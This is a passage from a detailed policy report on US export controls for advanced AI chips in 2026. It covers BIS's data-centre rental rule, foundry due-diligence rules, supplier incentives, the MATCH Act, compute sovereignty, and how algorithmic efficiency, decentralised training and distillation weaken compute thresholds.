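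An operator must have the licence by then, so one that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. A provider that is refused a licence will have to break its long contracts with Chinese customers or do without new American chips.

### Which countries need a licence

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. This applies even if the buyer is a Malaysian university with no Chinese partners. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

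Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need this licence, but the supplier must report each month what it shipped, how powerful the chips were and who received them. The exemption doesn't cover the data-centre control. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a site in Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier would need a licence under § 744.24 if the supplier knew that Microsoft would rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of those chips to Chinese firms.

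Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement. Holland & Knight lists it as a sixth country with one, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary names only five countries. Morrison Foerster and Greenberg Traurig together explain most of the difference. The November rule replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement with the earlier requirement for three groups of countries, and the Emirates belong to one of those groups. An earlier rule gives the country favourable treatment. Exporters therefore need to check whether a sale to the Emirates requires a licence, even though the country isn't on the new list of five.

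BIS dated its press release 15 November, the rule went on public display the next day, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. Greenberg Traurig gives 18 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, while the second National Law Review article gives 19 January. Sixty days from publication is 18 January, a federal holiday, which may explain the later date. The earlier date is safer for anyone who wants to comment.

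### Why the rule leaves out American data centres

A Chinese firm could still rent 1,000 B200s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this rule. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Sending chips from a Californian seller to a Texan data centre is not an export, because they stay in the United States. If the Texan company then changes customers, that is not an in-country transfer either, because BIS's regulations define such a transfer as a change within a *foreign* country.

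BIS left this gap by tying its control on renting to the movement and use of chips abroad, since it clearly has power to license those activities. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would probably cover the Texan rental, because its definition depends on where the user is in relation to the chip, not on whether the chip has left the country.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because Chinese firms already have reasons to avoid American data centres, where the US government can more easily demand information about their customers. But if the rule makes it harder to rent computing power in Malaysia, some firms may accept that risk and rent in Texas.

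### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". BIS already required a licence to ship chips to Chinese companies, and it now requires one to ship chips to data centres that serve them. This argument is reasonably strong for sales, because BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, and a chip shipped to Malaysia is an ordinary physical item. The old advice about computing services doesn't contradict this, because it concerned the company providing the service, not the one shipping the hardware.

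BIS's position is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and only the customer changes. Its regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change of use, but in 2009 BIS reasoned that a provider does not send its user any item. BIS now has to argue both that the provider still sends nothing and that the chip is transferred when a different user logs in.

The case for requiring a licence is weakest for a data centre that was already serving Chinese firms. If it has had the same customer since 2024, neither the user nor the use has changed. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the new licence would lift. This gap may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future exports.

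WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's powers, clearly allows the agency to regulate a service that a foreign company provides abroad. The firm also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed the extra power, and that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority. This is good evidence of what officials believed, but it isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

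In passages that Holland & Knight quotes, BIS also says the 2023 control "has never been limited only to" chips delivered to Chinese companies. In its view, the phrase "for an entity" also covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the buyer, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

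The older control and the new one can give different answers, as three imaginary data centres show. Each rents H100s to a single Chinese firm:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the Chinese firm rents | More than 50 percent? | More than 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No (about 9.5 million) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes (about 15.8 million) |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes (about 23.7 million) |

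A provider that looks only at the new threshold would miss the problem in the first row.

The words "for an entity" can support BIS's reading, especially if a Chinese firm arranged the purchase and then rented every chip. The 50 percent test is harder to defend, because nothing in the phrase suggests a percentage. BIS also did not announce this interpretation while the rentals were growing. The earlier rules were unclear, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that they "arguably" did not prevent remote use.

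The courts may not settle the matter soon, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual kinds of judicial review. The question might come up only if BIS penalises someone who then contests the penalty. Most data centres will probably comply anyway, since a provider that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips could hurt itself by challenging the agency that licenses them, even if it won.

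### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and Kuala Lumpur

China objected at once. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it contradicted understandings between the two countries, according to Global News. He promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. BIS had released the rule as President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

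VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the move as a sign that the United States was serious about closing loopholes. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought the timing had more to do with Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments.

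Most of the industry response has come from lawyers advising chip companies and data centres. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden throughout the supply chain. In 2024, SIIA warned that controls on American providers would send customers to foreign ones with weaker privacy and security standards. The November rule partly addresses this concern because it applies to foreign data centres that use American-controlled chips, but customers can still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips.

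Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. When BIS reviews licences for the five named countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Good records could therefore help Malaysian companies obtain chips.

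## Controlling through designers, manufacturers and sellers

The US government has little direct authority over a chip factory in Taiwan or a data centre in Malaysia. But nearly every company that helps make an advanced chip needs something American, such as design software, etching machines or a contract with Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore influence thousands of foreign buyers by setting rules for a few dozen suppliers.

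### How American law follows a chip made abroad

American export law mainly covers goods that leave the United States, but two rules extend it to goods made elsewhere. One is the *de minimis* rule, which covers a foreign product if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. A manufacturer can stay below that share by buying its parts in other countries.

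The *foreign direct product rule* is harder to avoid because it depends on how a product was made. BIS can control a foreign-made item if both of these are true:

1. The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it was made in a plant that is itself such a product, or whose major equipment is.
2. The item is of a kind that the rule covers, or is going to a country or company that the rule covers.

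American law can restrict the sale of a chip even when no American company designs, buys or sells it. Suppose a firm in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, to be shipped directly from Taiwan to China. If TSMC uses American machines to etch the chip, it needs a licence under American law to ship it. BIS considers it "extremely challenging" to make a chip above its performance limits without American technology, so in practice the rule covers almost all such chips.

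President Trump's first administration used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and BIS applied it to AI chips in October 2022. In December 2024 BIS extended it to some chipmaking equipment. The November 2026 rule keeps the earlier rule's worldwide coverage of AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster. It also stops companies from relying on the de minimis rule for the new data-centre control, so a server built in Malaysia is covered if it contains a controlled chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

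The weakness of the direct product rule is that it would not cover a factory with no American equipment or software. Each new use of the rule gives foreign companies another reason to look for substitutes.

### Tools and memory

BIS controls finished chips and also the machines and memory needed to make them, because China could otherwise produce its own. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the December 2024 rule added eight categories of controlled items and revised eight more, covering chipmaking equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory.

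High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. It supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A Chinese factory that can make 100,000 working processors but has memory for only 20,000 can finish only 20,000 AI chips that use this memory.

Lithography limits how many advanced chips China can make. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet immersion machines. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation.) The older machines use light of a longer wavelength, so a factory has to expose the finest layers several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. Chinese factories can still produce advanced chips, but fewer and at a higher cost.

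ASML and Nikon, a Japanese company, make these chipmaking machines. China has no domestic machine that can replace them for large-scale production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The machines need regular maintenance, so a toolmaker keeps some control over a machine after selling it.

The United States bars its own toolmakers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

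### The dies that reached Huawei

The weakness of relying on a foundry's own checks became clear in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. A *die* is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A packaging company then joins it to memory and other dies.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of the direct product rule. Press reports traced Huawei's TSMC dies to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In 2025 CSIS reported, citing unnamed government sources, that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC. That would be enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C processors, which use two each.

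Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If the CSIS report is right, a single customer that misled a foundry supplied China with more chips than smugglers probably did that year. The comparison is rough, because the CSIS figure isn't for a single year and an Ascend is weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

In its October 2023 guidance, BIS had already told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a *red flag*, a warning sign that a supplier must investigate before going ahead. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it with other dies. Foundries also had trouble checking their customers' claims, because a contract might bar them from analysing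 the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by reversing the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued three months after the discovery, says that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical", though it doesn't mention TSMC or Huawei.

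The rule applies to processors and other logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced process. When a foundry or packager wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes the chip is a data-centre chip in the strictest class. The company must follow the licensing rules for that class unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways.

**A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 *approved* designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A foundry can accept what they say about a chip's performance. Other designers could count as *authorised* if they were headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from either of two BIS country groups, made up mostly of allies, and had no parent company in Macau or Country Group D:5. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passed on to BIS every quarter.

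A foundry that packages the chip itself outside Macau and Country Group D:5 can confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS also listed 24 companies that it trusted to package and test chips. If one of them packages a chip, it can confirm the same transistor counts on the foundry's behalf.

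The foundry doesn't need to see the design to estimate the count:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but a package with two of these dies counts as 54 billion, well above it. BIS wants a trusted company to do the packaging because the foundry knows how large each die is, but only the packager knows how many go into the finished chip.

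The rule relies on two things that suppliers can measure, rather than on a chip's performance, which they struggled to determine. But it also catches harmless products, such as a large processor for a telecoms network, which can exceed 30 billion transistors without being an AI chip. The processor's designer then has to get BIS's approval or provide information through the foundry.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer had it only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applied on 13 April would have lost the status on 10 October if BIS had not approved its application by then.

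Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule probably weakened these checks. The foundry rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of Congress later urged the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks, apparently the foundry rule.

### What changed for foundries in November 2026

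The November 2026 rule restored a licence requirement for foundries and packagers. Holland & Knight explains that they need a licence to transfer certain chips in the strictest class to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

BIS also made the presumption harder to overcome. For designers that are neither approved nor authorised, a trusted company's packaging and transistor count may no longer be enough. The remaining ways to overcome the presumption depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

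BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in other countries, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The article calls the approved-packager route a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. It warns that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies, several of which are on BIS's approved list. Because BIS no longer trusts some of their customers, these companies may lose orders even though BIS still trusts them.

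Israeli designers can't become authorised because Israel isn't in either of the qualifying country groups. Unless BIS has already approved an Israeli designer, the foundry making its covered chips now needs a licence. A designer with no connection to China may therefore have to wait for a decision from BIS because of where it is headquartered.

### The duty to know a customer's customers

Foundries have to find out whose chip they are making. Under the November 2026 rule, sellers of finished chips and servers must also find out who will use them. Sellers need a licence if they know a data centre abroad will give covered companies more than 12,000,000 TPP. A note to the new section explains how a seller can show it did not know.

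The seller has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5 directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by setting up a Singapore company that it still controls and renting through it.

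A data centre's refusal or inability to answer is a red flag that counts against the seller, according to National Law Review. BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to supply 1,000 B200s to the Malaysian company. It asks who will rent them, and the company replies that its only customer is a reseller and that the rest is confidential. Datasection, the Japanese provider linked to Tencent, gave a similar explanation for not naming its final customer. Under the new rule, the server maker must then find out who the reseller's customers are, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

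Grunewald and Fist had identified an incentive for sellers to check only as much as the law required. The presumption removes that incentive, because a vague answer that used to protect the seller now puts the seller at risk.

A false answer is harder to deal with. Under the rule, the seller is expected to collect the results of the data centre's checks but need not repeat them, and a server maker may be unable to trace the owners of 200 companies in several countries. If the Malaysian company produces convincing records about a customer that is secretly Chinese, the seller may not know. BIS has not said how much checking it considers "sufficient".

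### Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business

Nvidia may have started limiting its customers' Chinese business before BIS issued the rule. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports*, 2026).

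Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally. It applies to data centres everywhere but not to existing leases. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it, and no written version has appeared. Other outlets repeated the story without adding sources, so the only evidence is what five unnamed people said. In its public response, Nvidia suggested the opposite, saying that American policy "encourages" cloud providers to take business from "everywhere they can".

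If the report is accurate, Nvidia's limit resembles the 50 percent test that BIS announced two weeks later as its reading of the 2023 rule. But BIS measures the share of total computing power that a Chinese company uses, while Nvidia reportedly limits the share of services sold. A provider that charged Chinese customers less could therefore stay within Nvidia's limit while giving them more than half of its computing power.

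Nvidia's condition also wouldn't keep a large provider within the new legal limit. If a data centre with 10,000 B200s rented 49 percent of them to Chinese firms, those firms would have 4,900 chips, or about 176 million TPP, which is almost 15 times the limit.

### What suppliers know, and what they stand to gain

Suppliers know things that a government would struggle to learn by itself. A foundry knows the exact size of each die it makes. A toolmaker that services a factory's machines sees inside the factory. Nvidia talks to data-centre operators years before they need chips, and its software can now report where many of its chips are.

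A chip seller doesn't always know who the final user is. Three direct customers accounted for about 36 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), but a direct customer can be a server builder that resells to many others. Nvidia may know that it sold 50,000 chips to a Taiwanese manufacturer but not which of them went to Malaysia.

Some buyers need Nvidia's financial backing to afford its equipment, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Libnanews puts the maximum value of Nvidia's conditional agreements with specialised compute providers at $32 billion. A company that backs its customers can demand to see their contracts, so Nvidia could learn a great deal about who rents the chips. But Nvidia also loses money if a provider turns away its largest customer and can't find another.

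Nvidia also has a more direct interest in Chinese demand. Companies headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or roughly 8 percent, of its revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Huang's lobbying helped reverse the 2025 ban on chip sales to China. Mathur reports that Nvidia also sought permission to sell Blackwell chips there, but the administration did not grant it.

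None of this shows that Nvidia has ignored warning signs. It could lose far more than 8 percent of its revenue if Congress or BIS decided that it couldn't be trusted. It can probably afford to refuse a small buyer with suspicious papers, especially when demand exceeds supply. The conflict is most serious with a large buyer whose papers are in order but whose story doesn't quite make sense. Refusing that buyer means losing a large sale, and if Nvidia accepts, nobody may ever find out.

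Suppliers are better at gathering facts than at deciding what to do about them. Rules work best when they require suppliers to provide information that others can check, such as a die's area or the names of a customer's owners. If a rule only tells the seller to be careful, the company that profits from the sale also decides the hardest cases.

### The MATCH Act

Toolmakers face a similar conflict, and allied governments share their interest in selling. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their toolmakers as strictly as the United States restricts its own. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in April 2026.

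Tom's Hardware describes two main restrictions. The first would stop sales of deep ultraviolet immersion machines to anyone in China. An early version also banned certain etching tools, but an amendment removed that ban. The second covers all facilities of five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Toolmakers would need a licence to sell equipment to these facilities, supply spare parts or service the machines already there, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse to grant one.

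The bill would first give allies time to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate version would allow 150 days, which officials could extend once by up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself, using the direct product rule. The House version would allow 240 days and forbid officials from using their waiver to accept weaker allied rules, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by Amuse on X that opposes the bill.

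The best argument for the bill is that Dutch engineers can repair machines in advanced Chinese factories where American engineers can't. As a result, American toolmakers lose business while the factories keep running. ChinaTalk adds that the bill would write the controls into law, so no future president could undo them alone. Supporters want that permanence, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

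Opponents say negotiation already works. Amuse on X recalls that the United States once required licences for two ASML models, and in 2024 the Dutch government updated its controls and took over the licensing. During Trump's first term, the Dutch also let a licence for an extreme ultraviolet machine bound for China lapse after American officials showed them an intelligence assessment. These cases show that allies will sometimes agree to restrict sales, but the Dutch have so far allowed servicing and might not agree to end it.

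ASML says China will account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 percent for 2025, perhaps because it leaves out servicing income. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. He also argues that the bill would speed up China's work on competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument makes sense, because Chinese factories have little reason to buy an inferior local machine while they can get a Dutch one.

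The bill's effect would depend largely on servicing. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. Without ASML's maintenance, however, Chinese factories would produce a growing share of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. This estimate assumes that Chinese engineers couldn't learn to do the maintenance themselves, which nobody has tested on a large scale.

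The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its sponsors were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, as supporters of the Chip Security Act were doing with that bill, and three House committee chairmen had publicly backed the plan. The Dutch foreign minister said in November that his government aimed to stop the MATCH Act from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the parliament also wrote to Congress asking it to reconsider.

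### Where the data centres are, and who controls them

The Netherlands can bargain because it has ASML. Most countries have no such company and are buyers of computing power. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), University of Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bóxī Wú examine these countries' position with a census of where AI data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supplied the chips.

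The researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. Only 132 of them, or 59 percent, had AI chips, and those were in 33 countries. Roughly five out of six countries therefore had no cloud region with AI chips.

The census counts locations, so a region with a few hundred old chips counts the same as one with 50,000 new ones. It also leaves out data centres that companies build only for themselves. It is better evidence of which countries have any rented AI computing power than of how much each one has.

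A country can be among the 33 and still have limited control, as three imaginary data centres in Malaysia show:

| | Location | Owner | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by a Malaysian company | Malaysia | Malaysia | Nvidia, United States |
| Run by Microsoft | Malaysia | United States | Nvidia, United States |
| Run by Alibaba | Malaysia | China | Huawei, China |

Malaysia has power over all three because they are on its territory. It can refuse building permits, limit their electricity, send inspectors or make them report their customers. It can also close them, but it would then lose the computing power it wanted to attract.

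A cloud provider's home government can demand data stored in Malaysia without Malaysia's permission. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require an American provider to hand over data that it controls, even if the server is abroad. Congress passed the law after Microsoft spent years resisting a demand for emails stored in Ireland. A Malaysian bank that rents from Microsoft in Kuala Lumpur is therefore exposed to American law as well as Malaysian law. If it rents from Alibaba, China's intelligence law may apply instead.

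The CLOUD Act covers data, but the November 2026 rule also uses a company's nationality to decide who gets chips. The rule exempts American buyers in the five named countries, which puts those countries' own providers at a disadvantage in their home markets and makes it more likely that local data centres will belong to American companies.

A company that owns its data centre still depends on the chip designer. The Malaysian company can run the chips it already has, but it needs Nvidia for software updates and for its next order. Nvidia has said it will require overseas providers to use its monitoring tool, and it has reportedly limited their Chinese business too. No Malaysian official voted on either condition. A company that refused could look for other chips, but Google's and AMD's are also American, and buying Huawei's would make it dependent on a Chinese company instead.

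Countries that only rent chips are also exposed to price increases. Observer reports that customers renewing long rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A government that had built its health service's AI systems on rented chips would probably have to pay the higher rate, since moving the systems takes time and other providers' prices had risen too.

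A country could try to avoid these controls by designing its own chips, if it values independence enough to pay for them. But it would still need a foundry, and any foundry that can make advanced chips almost certainly uses American tools. Israel has a successful chip design industry, but its designers still need BIS's approval before a factory in Taiwan can ship their most powerful chips without a licence.

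## When computing power is a poor proxy for AI capability

Controls on hardware, access and suppliers all restrict compute, but governments mostly care about what AI models can do. The controls therefore rest on the assumption that a company without much compute can't obtain a capable model. New ways of training, running and copying models weaken that assumption, though they don't affect all three kinds of control equally.

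### Getting the same result with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, for example by improving its design or its training data. Researchers measure this *algorithmic efficiency* by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. If a model takes C operations to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an equally capable model will need this many operations after t years:

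C / r^t

Nobody knows r precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 standard tests into a single capability scale and estimated r at 6, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide because they first had to estimate how much models improve from extra compute alone, and they could do this for only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly rates of about 5, 4 and 20. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

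These differences matter a great deal for a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Suppose a model needs exactly that many operations in 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, a developer could train it in 90 days on about 3,250 H100s. Two years later, an equally capable model would need much less:

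| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in 2028 | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 361 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

The November 2026 rule limits how many H100s Chinese firms can rent from a data centre before the data centre's supplier needs a licence. In 2026 the developer would need more than four times that limit. By 2028, even at the slowest of these rates, it would need less than half the limit.

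The last row is probably too extreme, because efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without important innovations of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models, and concluded that most of the rest came from methods that help more as compute increases. Someone with a single chip therefore can't count on a 3,600-fold saving in two years.

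Training a small model to a given level of capability now takes much less computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute needed to train such a model fell 50-fold in a little over two years. Some of that reduction may have come from training small models on the answers of larger ones, which would have required someone to train the larger models first.

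A government can respond by lowering its compute threshold, but each reduction extends the rules to more companies that pose no danger. *The Closing Window* adds that the necessary computing power may eventually fit in clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

This trend weakens access controls most, because they usually select customers by how much compute they use. It also weakens hardware controls, since each smuggled chip can do more useful work every year. Supplier controls hold up somewhat better, because a restriction on chipmaking machines limits how many chips a country can make, and officials don't have to guess how many a dangerous model would need.

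### Compute for running models

A model uses compute every time it answers a question. Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute with a standard formula, in which N is the number of the model's weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, in the training data:

training operations = 6 × N × D

About a third of the compute used to train a model goes on processing the text, and the rest on working out how to adjust the parameters. Running a finished model requires only the processing, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. A model trained on 1 trillion tokens will therefore have used as much compute in operation as in training once it has processed 3 trillion tokens for users.

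Developers can also use more compute for each answer. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce 100 answers and choose the best, which takes about 100 times as much compute as producing one. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such techniques can give a model frontier capabilities without further training, so a threshold on training compute misses those capabilities.

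The line between training and running models is also becoming less clear. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes one project, INTELLECT-2, in which generating the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the model.

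All this weakens rules that count only training operations, but it makes controlling access more useful. Cutting off a customer achieves little once it has downloaded its trained model, but a company that answers questions for a million people needs chips every day. If its provider cuts it off, its service stops, even though the company still has the model. The provider also has far longer to discover a customer's false identity, which might easily go undetected during a 60-day training run. The November 2026 limit suits this kind of control because it counts the computing power that Chinese firms can use, whether for training models or running them.

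A customer can still move its model to another provider or to its own chips. Someone who wants help planning a single cyberattack may need only a few chips for a few days, which no provider would find unusual. *Beyond Training* also warns against identifying powerful models by how much compute they use, since efficiency gains will make that measure unreliable too.

The main difficulty for hardware controls is measuring the chips. How fast a chip generates text often depends on how quickly it reads its memory, which total processing performance (TPP) does not measure. A chip just below a TPP threshold may therefore be poor for training but good for running models. The January 2026 limit on memory bandwidth partly addresses this.

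### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train a model without putting all the chips in one place. Large companies can link their own data centres, as Google has done for its Gemini models. Volunteers can also pool their computers over the internet, with nobody in overall control.

Large companies have a practical reason to spread training across several sites, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power to one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests building smaller data centres near power plants that have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Those sites would still be easy to find. A rule that counted each one separately would miss their combined computing power, but BIS already adds linked data centres together.

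Volunteers have a harder engineering problem because home internet connections are slow. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over such connections. Newer methods let each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, and compress what it sends. With these methods, the model learns a little less from each operation. Going from one site to eight reduces effective compute by about a third, and Epoch AI roughly projects that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as many operations.

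The newer methods also help a customer that stays below a limit by renting from several small data centres. If a Chinese firm spread its training across five unconnected sites with 700 H100s each and lost a third of its compute, it would still have the equivalent of more than 2,300 H100s in one place, about three times the November 2026 limit. The low traffic between the sites would make it harder for BIS to discover that the firm was using them together.

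The largest recent demonstrations of training over the internet are impressive but still small by frontier standards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way in a project that anyone could join. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.3 × 10^23 operations. The model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size, but one of those was Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and the comparison didn't control for differences in training data.

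*Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run on more ordinary equipment. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics processors, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The training took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, which 19 H100s could have performed in the same time. But no compute provider rented out a large cluster for the run, and no participant ever held the complete model.

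In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* doesn't change that estimate, since its compute is within the range Epoch AI had already described. The compute used for training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

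Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will train a frontier model by pooling their computers, because they would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 but not a current frontier model.

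Volunteers can undermine a fixed threshold without reaching the frontier. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^25 operations in 2026 will need 2.8 × 10^23 in 2028, less than it took to train *Covenant-72B*. Access controls can do little about this kind of training because there may be no compute provider to enforce them.

### Learning from another model's answers

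In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers to many questions. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, without seeing the strong model's code or parameters.

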